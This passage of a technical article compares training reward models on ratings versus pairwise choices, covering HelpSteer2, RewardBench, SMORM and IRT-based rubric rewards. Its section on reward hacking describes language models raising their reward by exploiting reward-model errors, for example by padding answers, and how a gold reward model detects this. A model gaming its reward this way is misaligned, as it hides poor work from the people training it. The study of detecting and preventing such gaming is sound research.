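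The researchers also used DPO to train one chatbot on the choices and another on converted ratings. The choice-trained chatbot scored 40.4 on AlpacaEval, against 32.6 for the other, and 52.8 against 47.7 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, they scored almost the same, 8.66 and 8.61 out of 10. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use GPT-4 to compare answers, while MT-Bench uses it to rate them. The advantage of training on choices therefore appeared mainly when the judge also made choices, though MT-Bench has only 80 questions, too few to measure small differences well. Neither chatbot matched the original model's 55.7 on Arena-Hard.

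The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made a much larger difference. With the same reward model, the Arena-Hard score was 58.6 using PPO and 85.0 using REINFORCE. A developer could easily credit the feedback format for a gain that came from a well-tuned algorithm.

### What newer benchmarks add

The combined model's RewardBench score of 94.1 put it ahead of more than 140 others on October 1, 2024, but the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Lambert lists 19 newer benchmarks for reward models, covering areas such as mathematics, images and software agents.

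Some of the hardest chat tasks in RewardBench use GPT-4's judgements as the correct answers, a weakness that was already visible in 2024. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, beat the combined model by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those tasks, but by no more than 2.2 points where people had supplied the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgements, which would help it predict more of them.

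*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. On most tasks, the reward model has to pick the one correct response among four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark. Part of the drop comes from having to rank the correct response above three wrong ones. A model that ranks it above each wrong response 93% of the time would rank it above all three only about 80% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

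One group of tasks also checks the gaps between scores. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", both "red" and "green" are correct. The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Forced choices could make this harder to learn, because annotators must pick a winner even when two answers are equally good.

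Benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance better in some uses than in others. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark score. They then used 17 reward models in PPO training. Those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced similarly good language models, provided that the reward model and the language model had a common origin and similar training prompts. Small differences in score, like those in the table above, may therefore have no effect on RLHF. They trained their own reward models only with the Bradley-Terry loss, so their experiments don't compare it with regression.

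### How often separate ratings and choices disagree

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, separate groups of 13 annotators gave the ratings and the choices. The table breaks down the disagreement described earlier between the formats for the 500 pairs that people judged.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the choices only | 17.5% |
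| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

In the paper's tables, total disagreement is 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the text swaps the two figures. Three-quarters of the human disagreements involve a tie, and these reflect differences in how finely the formats separate responses rather than contradictions.

Even the true reversals may have little to do with the format. Counting a tie in only one format as half an agreement, the ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time, while unrelated answers with the same shares of ties and wins would agree about 56% of the time. The 63.1% is close to the 62.7% agreement reported earlier between one annotator's choices and the consensus of three others, so most of the apparent conflict could be ordinary disagreement between people. The format may still matter, because the ratings and choices in the table each combine three people's answers,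 and two groups of three using the same format would probably agree more often than one person does with a group.

The researchers also asked people to rate two responses side by side, each from 1 to 7. These ratings ordered the responses differently from separate ratings on 58% of pairs, about as often as choices did. Seeing the responses together may therefore have changed what people paid attention to, as Bansal and colleagues suggest. To confirm this, they would have needed to collect separate ratings twice, from different people, and measure how often those disagreed.

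### Each format favours its own reward model

The choice-trained reward model's advantage disappeared when people rated the outputs instead of comparing them. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in three further experiments. The table shows the choice-trained system's win rate minus the rating-trained system's, so a negative number means that the rating-trained system did better.

| Experiment | Judge | Evaluation by choices | Evaluation by ratings |
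|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 responses, Alpaca-7B reward model | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best of 64 responses, RoBERTa reward model | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted to pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the best responses | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The third experiment used the same pairwise loss for both reward models, so its result can't be due to the loss function. The labels from ratings must differ in some way from the labels from choices.

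But GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied all the training labels and was also the judge in three of the four experiments. A reward model trained on its ratings learns what GPT-3.5-Turbo tends to rate highly, so the selected responses should do well when GPT-3.5-Turbo rates them. When people rated the responses instead, the rating-trained system led by only 0.7 points. Each win rate comes from 553 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

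The human judgements also don't show what would have happened if the developers had trained the reward models on human feedback. Anyone who repeats this experiment should have people supply both the training labels and the final judgements, with different people in each role.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Ratings and choices agreed closely in HelpSteer2 and poorly in the study by Bansal and colleagues, mainly because the two projects collected them differently. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated both responses just before choosing between them, and someone who has just given two responses a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to choose the one rated 2. In the other study, different people gave the ratings and the choices.

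Wang and colleagues widened the difference by removing outlying answers before calculating the correlation of 0.90. The responses in the other study all came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, so many pairs were close in quality. Where both formats produced a winner, the average ratings were 1.58 points apart when the formats agreed and 1.28 points apart when they disagreed.

HelpSteer2 therefore compares two ways of recording a side-by-side judgement. The similar RewardBench scores suggest that a developer who collects such judgements loses little by training on the ratings. The scores don't show that ratings of responses judged one at a time would work equally well, and the results on side-by-side ratings give some reason to doubt it.

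### Training on both formats at once

Wang and colleagues trained on ratings first and choices second. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both together. Their model, SMORM, turns a prompt and response into one list of features and passes it to two final layers, called heads. The comparison head produces a single score. The rating head predicts several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Training reduces the sum of two losses,

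ln(1 + e^(−g)) + Σₖ(sₖ − yₖ)²

where g is the gap between the comparison head's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, sₖ is the rating head's prediction for attribute k and yₖ is the actual rating. The program averages the first term over the comparisons and the second over the rated responses. The two datasets don't need to contain the same prompts or responses.

The joint models described earlier give each item one latent quality that explains both its ratings and its comparisons. SMORM is less strict because its two heads share features but have separate weights, so they can rank responses differently. This makes sense if ratings and choices measure somewhat different things.

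Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem linking the heads. If r_s is the comparison head's score and r_m is the average of the rating head's predictions, then

r_m ≥ c·r_s − ε

for every response, where c and ε are constants. The proof assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that responses which win comparisons tend to have features associated with high ratings. The researchers conclude that a high comparison score guarantees a respectable average across the attributes.

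This guarantee is weak unless ε is small. Bounded features keep both scores within fixed limits, so an inequality of this form holds for any two heads if ε is large enough. For example, if c is 0.5 and ε is 3, a comparison score of 4 guarantees only that the average attribute score is at least −1, which is below the bottom of a scale from 0 to 4. A higher comparison score also doesn't guarantee higher attribute scores, because it raises only the lower limit on their average.

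A second theorem states that, with enough data, training both heads together gives each a lower expected error than training it alone. The theorem assumes that one ideal set of features serves both heads, so each kind of feedback helps the network find those features. This assumption is plausible if raters and choosers respond to the same qualities. If they don't, a small network might have to learn features that are less than ideal for one or both heads.

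The results on RewardBench are in line with the second theorem.

| Model | Head | Comparisons | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Comparison | 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B | Comparison | 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Rating | 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Rating | 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The gains are large, but the joint models were also trained on more data. In the first row, for example, SMORM's training data included 20,000 rated responses that the ordinary reward model's did not. A fairer test would have converted those ratings into pairs and trained the ordinary model on them too, much as Wang and colleagues did in their control.

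The same problem affects the paper's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model beat one with 70 billion. The smaller model scored 89.0 and the larger one 88.8, but the smaller model was trained on 40,000 comparisons in addition to the ratings used to train the larger one. A newer 70-billion-parameter model trained by regression on HelpSteer2 ratings had already reached 93.0.

### Reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues were mainly concerned with reward hacking, in which a language model raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of writing better responses. For example, if long answers usually win comparisons, the language model may learn to pad its answers. Separate ratings for correctness and verbosity could help the reward model learn features that distinguish a correct answer from a long one.

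To detect reward hacking, the researchers used a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judges. If the trained reward model's scores keep rising while the gold scores fall, the language model is probably exploiting the trained reward model's errors. They tested for this with PPO and by picking the best of up to 405 responses. In some tests, the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data.

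With a Gemma 2B reward model and familiar prompts, ordinary Bradley-Terry training led to the expected problem, in which the gold score rose slowly early in PPO training and then fell while the reward model's own score kept rising. Under SMORM, both scores kept rising. SMORM also did best on prompts from a new source. Training two reward models separately and averaging their scores helped in PPO, but it did worse than the comparison-trained model alone when picking the best of many responses.

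The comparison head alone worked about as well as the average of both heads, so the developer can use the ratings during training and ignore the rating head afterwards. This result suggests that the ratings help by improving the features the two heads share.

This evidence is promising but limited. The gold model was trained on preference data, so it may make some of the same errors as the reward models it scores, and people might not agree that the responses kept improving. How much SMORM protected against reward hacking also depended on the setting. With Mistral 7B and new prompts, ordinary Bradley-Terry training showed no clear reward hacking, although SMORM still achieved higher gold scores.

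### Rewards from item response theory

None of these experiments corrects ratings for rater severity or scale use before training. Nobody appears to have published an RLHF reward model trained on human ratings first corrected for rater effects with an IRT model. Sachdeva and Boudol use many-facet models to study judges, as does *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. Kennedy and colleagues trained a network on corrected human scores, but to measure hate speech rather than to train a language model. PEBS adjusts an existing reward model's scores for each rater.

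The closest method for training language models is from Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Their rewards come from rubrics, which are lists of yes/no criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A language model, GPT-5.5, decides whether each response meets each criterion. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The new method instead treats the criteria as test items and assumes that

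P(response meets criterion) = Φ[a(z − b)]

where z is the response's quality, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A separate network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion, so the method also works on new rubrics. The reward is the most probable value of z, given all the verdicts and a normal distribution of quality.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all have discrimination 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A response that meets only the easiest criterion gets a reward of −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest gets −0.25. The usual method with equal weights would give both responses the same reward, as would a Rasch model, because its reward depends only on the number of criteria met. The rewards differ here because the model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

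Yazdani and colleagues used the rewards to train Qwen3.5-4B. Averaged over four datasets, its responses met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than those of a model trained on the usual reward. The method could also choose the most informative criteria to check. With half the criteria judged, it came within 0.1 points of the usual method with all of them judged. Each result comes from a single training run, so more runs are needed to confirm the small gains. Letting discrimination vary made little difference to how well the model predicted held-out verdicts, which suggests most of the benefit came from accounting for difficulty and the response's other verdicts.

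This method uses IRT to combine criteria, not to correct raters. GPT-5.5 is the only judge, so the model has no severities to compare.

A reward model that does correct for raters would be simple to define. It would replace the quality θ in a many-facet model with the network's score:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = r(x, y) − αⱼ − τₖ

Here αⱼ is the severity of rater j and τₖ is a threshold. Training would maximise the probability of the observed ratings. The network could then learn from raters who judged different responses, if the data recorded who gave each rating.

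HelpSteer2 would be a poor test of this idea, partly because it doesn't identify its raters. The same raters also scored both responses to a prompt, so most of their severity cancels when a benchmark compares the two.

Correcting for severity should matter more when different people rate different responses, or when a developer needs an absolute score. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data because a predicted helpfulness of 4 has a fixed meaning, unlike a Bradley-Terry score. But if harsh annotators rated most of the medical answers, a regression model could learn to score all medical answers too low, and a filter with a fixed threshold would discard good ones.
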